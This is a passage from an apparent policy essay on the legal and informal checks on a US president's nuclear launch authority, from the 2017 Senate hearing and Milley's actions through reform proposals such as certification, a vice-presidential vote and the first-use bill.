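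Milley's case suggests that an advisor who does something similar may face consequences years later. He faced no official consequences for four years, until the president he had worried about returned to power and imposed them. His pardon depended on a sympathetic president being in office on the right day.

Milley's calls to Li are easy to defend because eleven people were listening and someone wrote a summary. His trouble came from the meeting, which left no public record, and from a book that reported his private opinions. Some successors will decide not to hold such a meeting. A prudent one might decide to keep better records. He might also decide never to talk to an author, in which case the public would learn less about the next such meeting than it did about this one.

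## Refusing an order: the legal check and its limits

Milley promised Pelosi that the military would do nothing illegal, immoral or crazy, but the law backs only the first part of that promise. American service members must refuse an illegal order, including a nuclear one. This duty does not cover an order that is lawful but reckless. It is the only legal restraint that could still apply in the minutes after a president orders a launch, and in practice it would probably depend on one or two senior officers objecting very quickly.

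### The tests for a nuclear order

The fullest public discussion of this duty is the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Authority to Order the Use of Nuclear Weapons* (2019), the record of a hearing on November 14, 2017. No foreign affairs committee in either house had met on the subject since 1976. Trump had recently threatened North Korea with "fire and fury", and several senators said they were worried about him. The witnesses were Kehler, Feaver and Brian McKeon, the Pentagon's acting policy chief under President Obama.

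Kehler told the senators that an order must come from someone with the authority to give it and must comply with the law of armed conflict. Authentication settles the first point, but the second requires judgment. A strike must be aimed only at military targets (distinction) and serve a real military purpose (necessity), and the expected harm to civilians must not be excessive compared with the military advantage (proportionality).

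The United States holds that nuclear weapons are not inherently illegal, but that a commander can use them illegally. Lawyers therefore have to assess each strike. A small warhead used on a desert missile base and a large one used on a capital city are very different cases, though the launch procedure is the same for both.

Nobody at the hearing could say how strict the tests are. Senator Todd Young asked whether an officer may refuse only when no reasonable person could call the strike necessary or proportional, or under some other standard. Kehler said he could not describe the standard "off the top of my head". McKeon knew of no strict standard, since such cases seldom reach a court. Under the test Young described, a commander could refuse only extreme orders, far fewer than if he could rely on his own view of proportionality. Feaver said that officers presume an order from the chain of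 command to be legal, which points towards the narrower right to refuse.

Kehler also kept declared policy in mind when he was in command. In its 2010 review, the Obama administration said the United States would consider nuclear use only in "extreme circumstances" and promised not to use nuclear weapons against countries that had none and were meeting their obligations under the Non-Proliferation Treaty. But a president can change a policy, and Feaver pointed out a loophole in this one. The promise did not specify who decides whether a country is in compliance, and he assumed the White House would.

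### Whether the president may start the war

A nuclear first strike also raises the question of whether the president has the legal power to start the war. The Constitution gives Congress the power to declare war. McKeon told the senators that a president can act alone to defend the country against a sudden attack or to preempt an imminent one, but that Article II, which makes the president commander in chief, does not give him "carte blanche".

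McKeon relied partly on the executive branch's own test for when military action needs approval by Congress. In a 2011 opinion on the Libya operation, the Justice Department said this depends on the "nature, scope, and duration" of the fighting. McKeon could hardly imagine a conflict with Russia, China, North Korea or Iran that the United States could legally begin without a vote.

Much depends on what "imminent" means. McKeon's clearest example was a missile on a launchpad, with good intelligence that the enemy meant to fire it at the United States rather than test it. He did not think merely possessing a nuclear weapon was enough. Kehler said the military's category of early warning, when it has solid information that something will happen but nothing has been launched yet, is "not precisely defined". On Korea, Feaver thought lawyers might find existing authority in old UN resolutions,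 because the 1950s war ended only in an armistice.

A commander would be unlikely to refuse an order on the ground that Congress had not voted. Kehler agreed that legal authority for the use of force is part of the decision, but he also said that the extent of presidential power was for Congress "to hammer out and then provide to the military". McKeon warned that the executive branch's instinct will always be that Article II is enough. A commander who refused would be siding with Congress against the executive branch's lawyers on a question that presidents and Congress have disputed for decades.

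### Who applies the tests, and how fast

Kehler believed the final judgment on whether a strike was legal was his as head of Strategic Command. He expected to make it with the defense secretary, the chairman and their lawyers, who also take part in the decision conference. He said he would have made up his own mind even if the White House had told him the strike was legal. For the shorter-range weapons based in Europe, the judgment would fall to the head of European Command.

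Launch crews are in no position to judge whether an order is legal, as Kehler knew from his early years in a missile launch center. McKeon said the system is designed to spare a 23-year-old lieutenant that decision.

Lawyers clear the options in the black book in advance, so Senator Cory Booker asked Kehler in writing whether anyone would review the law again if the president picked one. Kehler replied that more discussion "would be appropriate" if the real situation were completely different from the ones the planners had considered. He did not say it would happen. A president who wanted to avoid a legal argument would therefore do best to choose a strike from the book, because an objector would have to show that circumstances had changed.

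Kehler and Feaver both thought the legal check works best when the president wants to strike first and there is time to talk. If the country is under attack, there may be no time for it, though Kehler could imagine saying "Wait. Stop." even then.

Blair's account of the launch procedure suggests that the head of Strategic Command can't stop an order by refusing to pass it on. He wrote that the Pentagon's launch message goes to the crews and to Strategic Command at the same moment. If so, the commander has to object during the conference, before the president authenticates the order. After that, only the officers on duty in the Pentagon command center could refuse in time, and they have much less rank and probably no lawyer beside them. McKeon, however, described the lawful chain of command as running from the president to the defense secretary to the head of Strategic Command, and Kos and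 Gibbons also describe the order as passing through Omaha. Under that procedure, the commander could refuse by not passing the order on.

### What the commanders said in November 2017

Senator Ben Cardin asked Kehler whether he would disobey the commander in chief if a nuclear first strike failed the test of proportionality. "Yes," Kehler said. The military must refuse an illegal order, though he conceded that reaching that conclusion would be "a very difficult conversation".

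Kehler was more careful about an order that arrived without the usual discussion. The committee's chairman, Bob Corker, described a scenario in which the call came out of the blue, without going through the National Security Council. Kehler did not think that skipping the Council would make an order illegal. When Senator Ron Johnson pressed him, he said he would have answered that he had a question and was "not ready to proceed". Johnson asked what would happen then, and Kehler said he did not know exactly.

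Four days later, at a conference in Canada, General Hyten promised to answer an illegal order with alternatives. According to the transcript from the Halifax International Security Forum (2017), he expected the president to ask what would be legal. "It's not that complicated," Hyten added. The Los Angeles Times (2017) reported that he and Trump had talked about such a scenario.

Hyten's answer is less reassuring than it sounds, because it depends on the president asking what would be legal. He did not say what would happen if the president insisted on the illegal order. As HuffPost noted, he also did not define an illegal launch order, though he mentioned his 36 years of training in the law of armed conflict. His most forceful remark was that an officer who carries out an unlawful order could go to jail for life.

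Senator Edward Markey reminded the hearing that refusing a lawful order is also a crime. A commander who doubted an order's legality would therefore risk prosecution whether they obeyed or refused, and would learn which choice was the crime only at a later trial, if one could be held.

### What would follow a refusal

McKeon gave the only detailed answer to the question of what would happen if a commander refused the president's order. He said the president would probably call the defense secretary and tell him to order the commander to comply. If the commander still resisted, McKeon said, "you either get a new Secretary of Defense or get a new commander". He thought this would be a constitutional crisis.

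A refusal would therefore delay the order, and the president could use that time to look for a replacement who would carry it out. The delay could still help, because tempers cool and other people hear about the order. But the refusal would not end the matter unless the replacement refused too. Markey doubted that any of these officials would resist a president who absolutely insisted, since the president had "pretty much" hired them all.

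Replacing a senior officer has become fairly ordinary. In October 2026 Defense Secretary Hegseth fired Lieutenant General Brett Sylvia, a senior planner on the Joint Staff. *Hegseth fires top Pentagon military planner* (Miller, 2026) counts nearly two dozen military leaders whom Hegseth had dismissed or forced to retire. These dismissals are not evidence that anyone has lost a job for refusing an order. Sylvia was accused of leaking classified information, according to *Senior US general fired, accused of leaking classified information* (Stewart, 2026). Still, a commander considering refusal would know that a successor could arrive quickly.

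Senator Rubio objected to relying on refusal. He accepted that soldiers must not obey an order to kill everyone in a village, but he did not want "bunker lawyers" up and down the chain disobeying whatever they disagreed with. He argued that voters decide whom to trust with nuclear weapons when they elect a president. This is a good argument against letting crews judge orders, but a weaker one against letting a four-star commander do so, because he has his own legal staff and the Senate confirmed him.

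No one has tested the last step, refusing the order. Booker asked Kehler for cases from the previous 50 years in which American officers had refused an order they thought unlawful. Kehler answered a slightly different question, writing that he personally knew of no case in which anyone had intentionally given officers an unlawful order. He did know of many cases in which lawyers had raised and resolved a problem before the order went out. McKeon remembered a commander who foresaw a non-nuclear order that he thought might be illegal and started asking Pentagon lawyers about it months ahead. The duty to refuse probably helps mostly by giving advisors a reason to speak up early, which is much less useful against a sudden order.

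### Major Hering's question

In late 1973 Major Harold Hering was training at Vandenberg Air Force Base in California to be a Minuteman missile officer. He had flown rescue helicopters in Vietnam, had won the Distinguished Flying Cross and was expecting a promotion. During a class he asked how he could know that an order to launch his missiles came from "a sane president".

The Air Force pulled Hering from the course. When he got no answer that satisfied him, he asked for other duties. The Air Force instead moved to discharge him for "failure to demonstrate acceptable qualities of leadership". He appealed to a board of inquiry, where the Air Force argued that an officer who carries out a launch order has no need to know whether it is lawful. Hering replied that he did have a need to know, "because I am a human being". The board ruled against him in 1975. He became a long-haul truck driver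 and later a counselor.

General Russell Dougherty, who headed the Strategic Air Command, maintained that Hering had always put conditions on his willingness to turn the key. Hering denied this in a 2017 radio interview, insisting that he would have followed orders, though with a troubled conscience, and had only wanted to know what checks existed above him. If that is true, he lost his career for asking about safeguards. But if Dougherty was right, the Air Force had a serious reason to take Hering off missile duty, because a force whose officers each decide whether the president is fit to give an order would be unreliable in a real attack, and an enemy might notice.

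Kehler's 2017 testimony supports parts of both positions. He agreed that a crew cannot judge whether an order is legal. He also said that crews must have complete confidence that the people above them have applied the law, and he recommended better training on where the safeguards are. Hering had wanted roughly this explanation in 1973.

The legal check still would not have answered Hering's question, which was about the president's sanity. The law of armed conflict applies to the strike, so a president who has lost his mind can order one that passes every legal test.

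### Lawful but reckless

A few days after Hyten spoke, The Intercept (2017) objected that the generals' promise offered no protection against a legal strike. Blair later made the same objection.

Some of the most dangerous orders a president could give would probably be legal. Suppose an enemy sinks an American warship and the president responds with one small warhead on a remote naval base. A lawyer might well approve the strike because the target is military, few civilians live nearby, and the United States is responding to an attack, but it could still start a nuclear war. Feaver warned the senators that a single detonation might set off a spiral that threatened civilization, and Kehler agreed in principle. The proportionality test, which compares the civilian harm expected from an attack with its military advantage, is a poor way to judge what the other side will do next.

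A launch on a false alarm might be lawful too. If satellites and radar both seemed to show incoming missiles, a president who fired back with an option lawyers had already approved would be defending the country, as far as anyone on the call could tell. Senator Jeff Merkley put into the record an article describing more than a dozen false alarms and similar scares, including one in 1979 caused by a training video. Kehler replied in writing that, in the cases he knew of, operators had spotted the mistake long before anyone considered an attack. The protection came from people doubting the data rather than from the duty to refuse illegal orders.

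CNAS's *The President (Probably) Isn't Going To Nuke Anything This Week* (2021), published a week after Milley's call with Pelosi, correctly argued that presidents cannot use nuclear weapons however they want, which people often forget. But Kos and Gibbons write that a president can still ignore all his advisors as long as the decision stays within US and international law.

Hyten's approach might even make a reckless order easier to carry out. If the president wants to hit a city and the commander offers him a legal strike on a base outside it, the commander has done his duty and saved many lives, but the country may still be in a nuclear war. An officer who refuses the lawful strike has no legal protection. He can argue or offer to resign. If he goes further, he is relying on his own idea of what the country needs, as Schlesinger and Milley did.

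### The dispute over reminding the troops

In November 2025 several Democratic members of Congress who had served in the military or the intelligence agencies released a video telling service members that they can refuse illegal orders. Hegseth threatened to court-martial one of them, Senator Mark Kelly of Arizona, a retired Navy captain. After further threats of demotion and lost retirement pay, Kelly sued in January 2026, according to Raw Story's *Pete Hegseth sued by Mark Kelly after demotion threat* (2026). The Free Speech Center's *Mark Kelly v. Pete Hegseth* (2026) describes the suit as an attempt to stop Hegseth from punishing Kelly for criticizing the administration.

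The rule in the video was not new or controversial. Kehler, also a retired officer, had told the Senate the same thing eight years earlier, and both parties thanked him. Retired officers remain subject to military law, so Hegseth could act against Kelly in ways he could not act against the others in the video who had left the service without a military pension. He used Kelly's rank and retirement pay against him, much as he had ordered a review that could affect Milley's retirement rank.

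Some criticism of the video is fair. A general reminder that names no order encourages troops to suspect the orders they already have, and Rubio had urged politicians in 2017 to be careful how they discuss the subject. But Hegseth went far beyond disagreeing. If a retired captain can lose his pension for restating the rule, a serving officer may hesitate to ask whether an order is legal, and Kehler's account of the nuclear check depends on officers asking that question.

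### The nuclear question in the Iran war

The United States began striking Iran on February 28, 2026, and the war tested the legal limits on the president in practice. McKeon had told the Senate that the United States would need approval from Congress to start a war with Iran unless an attack was imminent. The administration claimed that Iran's nuclear and missile programs posed an imminent threat, but the Arms Control Association's *Did Iran's Nuclear and Missile Programs Pose an Imminent Threat?* (2026) found no evidence for this.

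A 1973 law requires the president to seek approval for military action that lasts more than 60 days. As that deadline arrived, the administration argued that it did not need a vote because a ceasefire in early April had already ended the war (Fortune, 2026). In June the Senate joined the House in voting to end the conflict, the first time both chambers had done so (Murray, 2026, *Senate joins House in rebuke of Trump over his war in Iran*). By then the armed forces had been carrying out the president's orders for months. The lack of a vote did not stop the war from starting, and it would be unwise to expect it to stop a nuclear order.

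The nuclear question came up on April 7, when Trump wrote that a "whole civilization will die tonight" if Iran did not make a deal and open the Strait of Hormuz. He announced a two-week ceasefire later that day. In *Trump Dismisses Using Nuclear Arms Against Iran as Talks Stall*, Davenport (2026) reports that Trump said on April 23 he would not use a nuclear weapon against Iran and that nobody should ever be allowed to use one.

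An order to carry out the April 7 threat as written would have been about the easiest for a commander to refuse on legal grounds. A strike meant to destroy a civilization fails the test of distinction, whatever weapon is used. An order to use a single warhead on a deeply buried enrichment plant would be much harder to refuse. The plant could count as a military target, and civilian deaths might be low, depending on the fallout. The president could argue that the alternative was sending thousands of troops to seize Iran's enriched uranium, an operation that Davenport expects would take weeks. The best legal objection would be that the strike was unnecessary. Trump himself supplied evidence for this on April 23, when he said that the United States had "decimated" Iran "in a very conventional way".

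The rule that Congress decides on war would help even less at that stage, because the war would already have begun. A lawyer could argue that using nuclear weapons changes the nature and scope of the fighting so much that it needs its own vote. An administration that had fought Iran without any vote would be very unlikely to agree.

In *Why Congress and senior officials must deny Trump a 'nuclear escape'*, published in May with the ceasefire in place, Slovic and McDermott (2026) urged legislators and officials to act before any such order came. They argued that Trump has many of the psychological characteristics that could lead a president to "unwise and indefensible" use of nuclear weapons. Their concern is close to Hering's and has the same legal difficulty. An officer may refuse a strike because it is illegal, but not because it is unwise or because he distrusts the president's state of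 mind. To deny the president a lawful nuclear option, officials would have to go beyond the duty to refuse illegal orders and use the kind of informal check Schlesinger tried. Congress is better placed because it can change the law.

On November 2, in *A Nuclear Strike On Iran?*, Altman (2026) called the idea absurd but thought it still needed discussing.

A commander who refused would need political support very quickly, and the polls are only mildly encouraging. Knight-Boyle cites a survey by the Chicago Council on Global Affairs and the Carnegie Corporation in which 61 percent of Americans were somewhat or very uncomfortable with the president's sole authority. Kos and Gibbons report that majorities in a 2023 poll wanted military leaders and Congress to have a larger role in the decision. But these answers are about the rule in general, and people who dislike it might still side with an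 elected president against a general who defied him during a war, especially if the president said the strike would save American lives.

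## When informal checks work, and what could replace them

An advisor can stop a lawful but reckless nuclear order only through an informal check. For the check to work, he has to learn of the order in time, judge it correctly, and get the people who would carry it out to listen to him instead of the president.

### What the advisor needs

Whether an advisor learns of an order in time depends mostly on whom the president calls. An advisor in the decision conference hears the president choose. One who is asleep or left out by the president must find out in the minute or two that the Pentagon command center needs to send the launch message. Milley was trying to address this problem when he told his officers to get the right people on the line.

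The advisor then has to tell a reckless order from a justified one with whatever information he has, and even an experienced advisor can get this wrong. The officials who met in October 1973 knew a great deal about the Soviet Union but still misread Brezhnev's letter, because most of them did not know what Kissinger had told the Israelis.

Obedience is probably the hardest part of an informal check. Knight-Boyle notes that nobody in the launch chain would have had to follow Schlesinger's or Milley's instructions, and that the two men might have had no way to stop a launch even after hearing of it. In *Safeguarding Nuclear Launch Procedures* (2017), political scientist Richard Betts and law professor Matthew Waxman likewise call any plan that relies on disobedience without clear legal backing "unreliable".

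Advisors do best when they don't need anyone to obey them. For example, by Kissinger's account, he and Laird held back Nixon's 1969 order to bomb Damascus airport.

### An example with numbers

Nobody can estimate how often an advisor would succeed, because no advisor is known to have tried to stop an authenticated nuclear order. The figures here only illustrate how the conditions combine. Suppose an advisor has a 0.8 chance of learning about a reckless order in time. If he learns of it, he has a 0.7 chance of judging it correctly, and if he objects, there is a 0.6 chance that the officers obey him. His chance of stopping the order is 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.6, or about 0.34. The order would therefore get through about two times in three, even though he is more likely than not to succeed at each step.

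A second advisor with the same chance of success helps a good deal if he is independent of the first. The chance that both fail is 0.66 × 0.66, or about 0.44, so the chance that at least one succeeds is about 0.56.

Real advisors are rarely independent. If both would hear of the order only through the same report from the command center, the 0.8 chance that the report arrives counts only once. If it does arrive, each advisor has a 0.42 chance of judging correctly and being obeyed, and the chance that at least one succeeds is about 0.66. Multiplying by 0.8 gives an overall chance of 0.53.

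That loss is small only if the report goes out as reliably as before. If someone withholds it, no advisor can act and the chance is zero, whether there are two advisors or ten. The president, an aide or anyone who controls the system that places the calls could withhold it. The president whose order most needs checking is also the one most likely to leave advisors out, so an average figure like 0.8 is probably too high for the cases that matter.

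The figure falls further if the advisors share more than the report. If they also rely on the same briefing, so that they judge rightly or wrongly together, it falls to about 0.47. If a single duty officer decides whether to obey either of them, it falls back to 0.34, so the second advisor adds nothing.

Better legal backing would help about as much as adding a second person. If a law raised the chance that an advisor is obeyed from 0.6 to 0.9, a single advisor would stop the order about half the time.

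### Wrongful blocks and the always/never problem

The same check can stop a lawful and justified order. If the advisor mistakes one justified order in ten for a reckless one, and the other figures are unchanged, he wrongly blocks 0.8 × 0.1 × 0.6, or about 5 percent of justified orders. Two independent advisors would block about 9 percent.

Whether the second advisor is worth having depends on how common reckless orders are and how much harm each kind of mistake does. He stops an extra 22 percent of reckless orders but also blocks almost 5 percent more of the justified ones. If both mistakes did equal harm, he would be worth having only if more than about 17 percent of orders were reckless. If letting a reckless order through were five times as bad as blocking a justified one, 4 percent would be enough.

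Whether wrongly blocking a launch order does more harm than wrongly obeying one depends on whether enemy missiles are on their way. If the president wants to strike first, he can repeat a wrongly blocked order an hour later, after an argument, but nobody can recall a launched missile. If the country is under attack, it could lose its land-based missiles and perhaps its president during an hour's delay, though its submarines would survive. The case for an informal check is therefore much stronger for a first strike.

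Peter Feaver described this tension to the Senate Foreign Relations Committee by its usual name, the "always/never" dilemma. Nuclear weapons must always be available when the president orders their use, and they must never be used by accident or without authority. A measure that helps meet one requirement can make the other harder to meet. For example, letting lower commanders launch on their own makes it harder for an enemy to disarm the country with a surprise attack, but also makes an unauthorized launch more likely.

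"Never" in this sense does not cover a president's reckless order, because the president has authorized it. By the system's standards, an advisor who blocks such an order causes an "always" failure. People who favor informal checks want "never" to cover some authorized launches too, and they disagree with the system's designers about what the system is for.

A check can also affect deterrence when nobody has given an order. At the hearing, Senator Rubio worried that foreign leaders might miscalculate if they thought American politics would hold the president back, and that allies might build their own nuclear weapons if they doubted American protection. Whitlark (2019), in *Should Presidential Command Over Nuclear Launch Have Limitations?*, adds that an adversary might be tempted to strike first if it doubts the arsenal will work. *The Danger of Tampering with America's Nuclear Command and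 Control System* (2017), a reply to Betts and Waxman, begins with the system's record of helping to deter nuclear use for more than seventy years.

These worries are weaker for an informal check than for a law. No adversary could plan an attack around the hope that a particular general would stop the president from using nuclear weapons, especially in retaliation. Allies have more reason to worry, because the United States keeps open the option of using nuclear weapons first to defend them, and an advisor is most likely to object to a first strike.

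Kehler told the senators that conflicting signals could leave crews confused at a critical moment. A spoken instruction that contradicts the written procedure is such a signal, so what Schlesinger said he did carried that risk.

### The case for a last human restraint

The defenders' argument has four premises. A president can lawfully give an order that would kill millions of people for no good reason. No law lets anyone stop the order. Nobody can undo it. And some advisor would recognize that the order was unjustified and could at least slow it down. If all four are true, the country is better off with senior officials who are willing to try.

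The first three are hard to dispute. For the fourth, defenders can point to the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov. In 1983, Soviet satellites mistook sunlight reflected from clouds for American missiles. According to a fact sheet in the record of the 2017 hearing, checks made in the time available found no fault in the equipment, and procedure called for the officer on duty to recommend a launch. Petrov instead judged the warning false.

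But Petrov was assessing a warning, which was his job, and no leader had ordered anything. His case shows that one person's doubt can matter, but not that an advisor could stop a president who had made up his mind. According to the fact sheet, the night could have ended very differently with another officer on duty. Wellerstein also mentions Petrov and calls such acts "by definition ad hoc, not to be relied upon".

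The argument is also not enough to defend Schlesinger and Milley, because one can believe that an advisor should stall a mad order and still not want advisors to make arrangements for it in advance. Defenders would answer that an unprepared advisor would almost certainly fail, since officers who had never heard of his objection would follow the procedure they had practiced. They are probably right, but preparing to stall an order is still harder to excuse than improvising.

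### Civilian control

Critics point out that voters choose a president partly to decide whether to use nuclear weapons, while generals and cabinet secretaries are appointed. If these appointees decide which nuclear orders take effect, they take a power that voters gave to someone else, even when they prevent a disaster. Betts and Waxman accept this point, although they want more restraints on the president. They write that insubordination may look desirable in such a case but would do great damage to civilian control.

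The concern dates back to the start of sole authority. In 1948 Truman told his defense secretary that he did not want "some dashing lieutenant colonel" deciding when to drop an atomic bomb, according to Knight-Boyle.

The best reply is that Truman's lieutenant colonel would have started a nuclear war, whereas the advisor in question would prevent one. The president could still argue with him, replace him and give the order again. Some informal checks also don't override anyone. In a 2021 editorial that The Japan Times carried, Bloomberg Opinion's editorial board thought it unclear whether Milley had tried to usurp civilian control or had only asked officers to keep him informed. The board thought asking to be kept informed was reasonable when acting officials, some only weeks into the job, were running much of the Pentagon.

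This reply works for delay and for requests to be kept informed. It is less convincing for an instruction to hold the president's orders, because a general who blocks one order on his own judgment sets an example for another who wants to block an order to end a war. Officials who get used to deciding without the president also don't always choose restraint, as in 1973, when they raised the alert level of the whole nuclear force.

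### Secrecy, turnover and the unchecked advisor

A president who learns that an advisor plans to screen his orders can dismiss the advisor or call someone else. Rerouting therefore works only while the president doesn't know about it, so Congress, the courts and voters can't examine it either. The public learned about Schlesinger's instruction and Milley's meeting only after Nixon and Trump had left office.

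Defenders can answer that some of the restraint is already public. Kehler and Hyten said publicly that they would question a strange order, and a president who expects questions might think harder before giving such an order. But neither general promised to hold back a lawful order, and no serving officer could announce a plan to do so and keep his job.

A check that rests on personal choice also depends on who holds the office, which is why Senator Markey put little trust in officials the president had hired. In *The Next Congress Needs to Reclaim Its Oversight of the Department of Defense*, Cassidy and Swick (2026) report that Hegseth plans to cut the number of generals and admirals by 20 percent. If one administration chooses which officers stay, those officers may be less inclined to object.

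Formal checks depend on appointees too, and an attorney general who would sign anything is no safeguard. But a written rule makes a failure visible, while an informal check lapses unnoticed when a new chairman doesn't hold the meeting.

The last objection is that nobody checks the advisor. Kissinger, who did the most to shape the response in October 1973, had a personal reason to keep quiet about what had provoked Brezhnev. Defenders can point to two safeguards, but both are weak. An advisor who blocks an order needs other people's cooperation, but a duty officer is in a poor position to doubt the defense secretary. Congress can question the advisor afterwards, as it questioned Milley, but the inspector general closed the first inquiry into Milley without explaining why.

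Requiring the advisor to report immediately to someone outside the president's control would help. The Bloomberg board proposed notifying the vice president and both parties' congressional leaders of any order for a preemptive nuclear strike. The same rule could apply when an official holds back such an order.

### Certification by two cabinet officers

Betts and Waxman published their proposal five days after the Senate hearing. It grew out of a study group of nuclear and military experts at Columbia University. Before a nuclear first strike, the defense secretary or a designated substitute would have to certify that the order really came from the president, and the attorney general or a substitute would have to certify that it was legal. The rule would not apply when the country was under attack. Betts and Waxman would prefer that the executive branch adopt it, but think Congress could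 impose it.

They meant it to protect the president's power as well as limit it. Officers might refuse a strange order because they doubted it was genuine, and the certificates would resolve that doubt. The rule would also make it harder for a hacker, or an unstable aide carrying the football, to start a war with a false order.

In the numerical example, certification ensures that two more people learn of the order, and it gives officers a legal reason to wait for them. It does little to improve the quality of the judgment, because the defense secretary would vouch for the president's identity, which the code already establishes, and the attorney general would consider only the law. Greg Weaver, the former Joint Staff planner, told Knight-Boyle that a strike killing 7 million Russian civilians could be proportionate if it saved 170 million Americans, provided planners could show the lawyers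 that it would. An attorney general might certify a very large strike in good faith, which would make the order harder for officers to resist than one without certificates.

Knight-Boyle also thinks that a certificate would in practice give unelected officials a veto. She adds that somebody would have to decide whether the country was under attack, and an argument about that could slow a response when speed mattered. For a first strike, though, delay is the purpose of the rule. Whitlark prefers to have defense and legal officials discuss possible scenarios with Congress in peacetime, since they already take part in the launch process. Air University's *Worried about POTUS Nuclear Weapons Authorization* suggests that the senior officials around the president are a sufficient safeguard. But they can be a safeguard only if the call reaches them and the president wants to listen.

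The more serious weakness is that the president can dismiss both certifiers, much as Nixon forced out an attorney general to get rid of Cox. A bill that Representative Scott Peters introduced in May 2025 would have the defense secretary certify to Congress that a first-strike order is valid and legal, which would at least involve people the president can't fire.

### A second vote

Everyone else who handles American nuclear weapons works under a two-person rule. Senator Tom Udall asked the 2017 witnesses why the rule doesn't cover the president, and whether the vice president or another constitutional officer should have to approve a first strike. Unlike an official who only certifies an order, this second person could refuse because the strike was a terrible idea, and so could block an order that was lawful but reckless.

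The idea has precedents. A comparison of nuclear-armed states published by War on the Rocks found that almost all claim to have some form of two-person rule, and that many give a role to a defense minister or the head of the general staff, though the details are often unclear. Under the Quebec Agreement of 1943, the United States needed British consent to use atomic bombs against a third country, according to *Presidential unilateral nuclear use authority under Truman*, a page of the website The President and the Bomb. Knight-Boyle writes that the Atomic Energy Act of 1946 voided the agreement, and that Truman later refused to promise the British prime minister even consultation.

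Wellerstein has suggested that anyone who wanted to add a check should build it into the technology, so that using the weapons would require two people's authorization. The main drawback, which he also notes, is that deterrence could weaken if the two disagreed or one of them was out of reach.

In the illustrative figures, requiring a second code to use the weapons would stop more reckless orders but also more justified ones. Nobody would have to disobey an order, so the 0.6 drops out. A reckless order would go through only if the president reached the second person and that person misjudged it, a probability of 0.8 × 0.3, or 0.24. The rule would therefore stop 76 percent of reckless orders, compared with 34 percent for a single informal advisor. But it would also stop 28 percent of justified orders, up from 5 percent, because the second person could be out of reach or mistaken. With hours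 to find the second person, the rule would stop 70 percent of reckless orders and 10 percent of justified ones, so a second vote makes far more sense for a first strike than for retaliation.

The vice president is a better choice than a cabinet member because voters elect the vice president, whom the president can't dismiss. That answers much of the civilian-control objection but not the constitutional one. McKeon told Udall that "hard cases make bad law" and doubted that it was wise to dilute the commander in chief's authority. He also said that changing the process out of distrust for one president would set a bad precedent for later ones.

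### Barring first use without Congress

Versions of the third proposal have been before Congress the longest. Whitlark notes that Senator William Fulbright tried in 1972 to bar the president from using nuclear weapons unless Congress had declared war. Markey and Representative Ted Lieu first introduced their version during the Obama administration. The current version is H.R. 669 in the House and S. 192 in the Senate.

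The U.S. Senate's *Restricting First Use of Nuclear Weapons Act of 2025* (2025) would bar the government from spending money on a first-use nuclear strike unless Congress has declared war and expressly authorized the strike in that declaration. This would make many reckless orders illegal. An officer would need to know only whether Congress had authorized the strike, which is much easier than judging whether it was proportionate.

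The bill's definition of first use has changed since 2019. *Sen Markey, Rep. Lieu Reintroduce Bill to Require Congressional Approval* (2019), a release from Lieu's office, describes a version in which the president decided whether an enemy had launched a nuclear strike first. Under the 2025 text, the defense secretary and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs must confirm to the president that there has been a nuclear strike on the United States, its territories or its allies. Without their confirmation, any American nuclear strike counts as first use. The bill would give the chairman a formal role in a decision that Milley, as chairman, could only influence.

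That clause could wrongly block a launch. It names no substitutes for the two officials, and Blair reported that alerts often failed to reach key advisors. It is also unclear whether missiles still in flight count as a strike. If they don't, the bill would rule out launching under attack. Some of its supporters might welcome that, but it goes well beyond stopping a president from starting a nuclear war.

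Critics have mostly made other objections. Blair thought the bill a good step, but pointed out in Princeton Alumni Weekly's *Q&A* that a president might make an ill-conceived nuclear decision years into a war. Knight-Boyle thinks that limiting a commander in chief during a war raises serious constitutional problems. The bill's text deals with Blair's case better than he allowed, since an ordinary declaration of war would not be enough to authorize nuclear use. His concern would apply only after Congress had specifically authorized it. The constitutional problem is harder. According to a paper from the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), there is little doubt that a president may answer a nuclear attack without asking Congress, but the limits on other uses are a more difficult question.

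Whitlark doubts that any president could get such a vote from a divided Congress, however long he had, and fears that adversaries would exploit this. A supporter of the bill would see that difficulty as an advantage if the president wanted to launch an unprovoked first strike. Her argument is stronger when an ally is losing a war to a nuclear power and wants Washington to maintain the threat of a first strike.

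The bill has never come close to passing. The 2017 version died in committee. Corker, who chaired that year's hearing, told reporters afterwards that he saw no legislative solution "today", and the Union of Concerned Scientists noted that the bill lacked bipartisan support. Just Security's *Repairing and Strengthening Norms of Nuclear Restraint* (2022) observed that no law on the launch decision had passed in the year after the Capitol attack. Markey had 13 Senate cosponsors in 2017 and six in 2025. He also drafted the rule as an amendment, *Restriction on First-Use Nuclear Strikes* (2025), to the annual defense bill.

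In July 2026 the legislation tracker PolicySoup still showed H.R. 669 in committee. Another tracker, BillTrack50, recorded no action on S. 192 after its referral to the Foreign Relations Committee in January 2025. Cassidy and Swick report that Congress adjourned at the end of September until after the midterm elections, while that year's defense bill was stalled in the Senate. Both nuclear bills will lapse when the next Congress begins on January 3, 2027, and they are very unlikely to pass before then. Before the midterms, Cassidy and Swick thought it increasingly likely that Democrats would win at least partial control of Congress. If they did, a new version might get a hearing, but the president could veto it.

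Even an enacted law might not restrain the president. According to Cassidy and Swick, the administration has said of recent defense legislation that Congress lacks the authority to limit the administration's power. They write that Congress would have to enforce its statutes through funding, oversight or impeachment, all of which take far longer than a launch. Once a launch was ordered, the law could stop it only if officers relied on that law to refuse the order.

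### Giving advisors more time

Feaver thought the best reforms would give people more time to deliberate. William Perry, a former defense secretary, and Tom Collina want to take land-based missiles off high alert and end the option of launching on warning. That would leave the decision with the president but give advisors longer to reach him.

According to Knight-Boyle, Weaver sees two problems with switching the missiles off. Their guidance systems often fail to restart, and in a crisis both sides would race to get their missiles ready again, which might tempt the faster one to strike. These are good reasons to keep the missiles switched on, but weaker reasons to keep planning to launch on warning, which a president could give up without changing the hardware.

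Whitlark's suggestions are simpler. She wants presidents to learn more about nuclear weapons and to practice deciding whether to use them, though she concedes that they may avoid exercises for fear that someone will leak a poor performance.

### What the proposals would have changed

| Proposal | October 1973 | Summer 1974 | January 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certification | No effect on an alert | Schlesinger would have had a lawful role in a first-strike order | The acting defense secretary and acting attorney general would have had the formal role, and Milley none |
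| Vice president's vote | No effect on an alert, and no vice president in office | Ford could have refused a first strike | Mike Pence could have refused a first strike |
| H.R. 669 / S. 192 | No effect on an alert | A first strike would have been illegal | A first strike would have been illegal |

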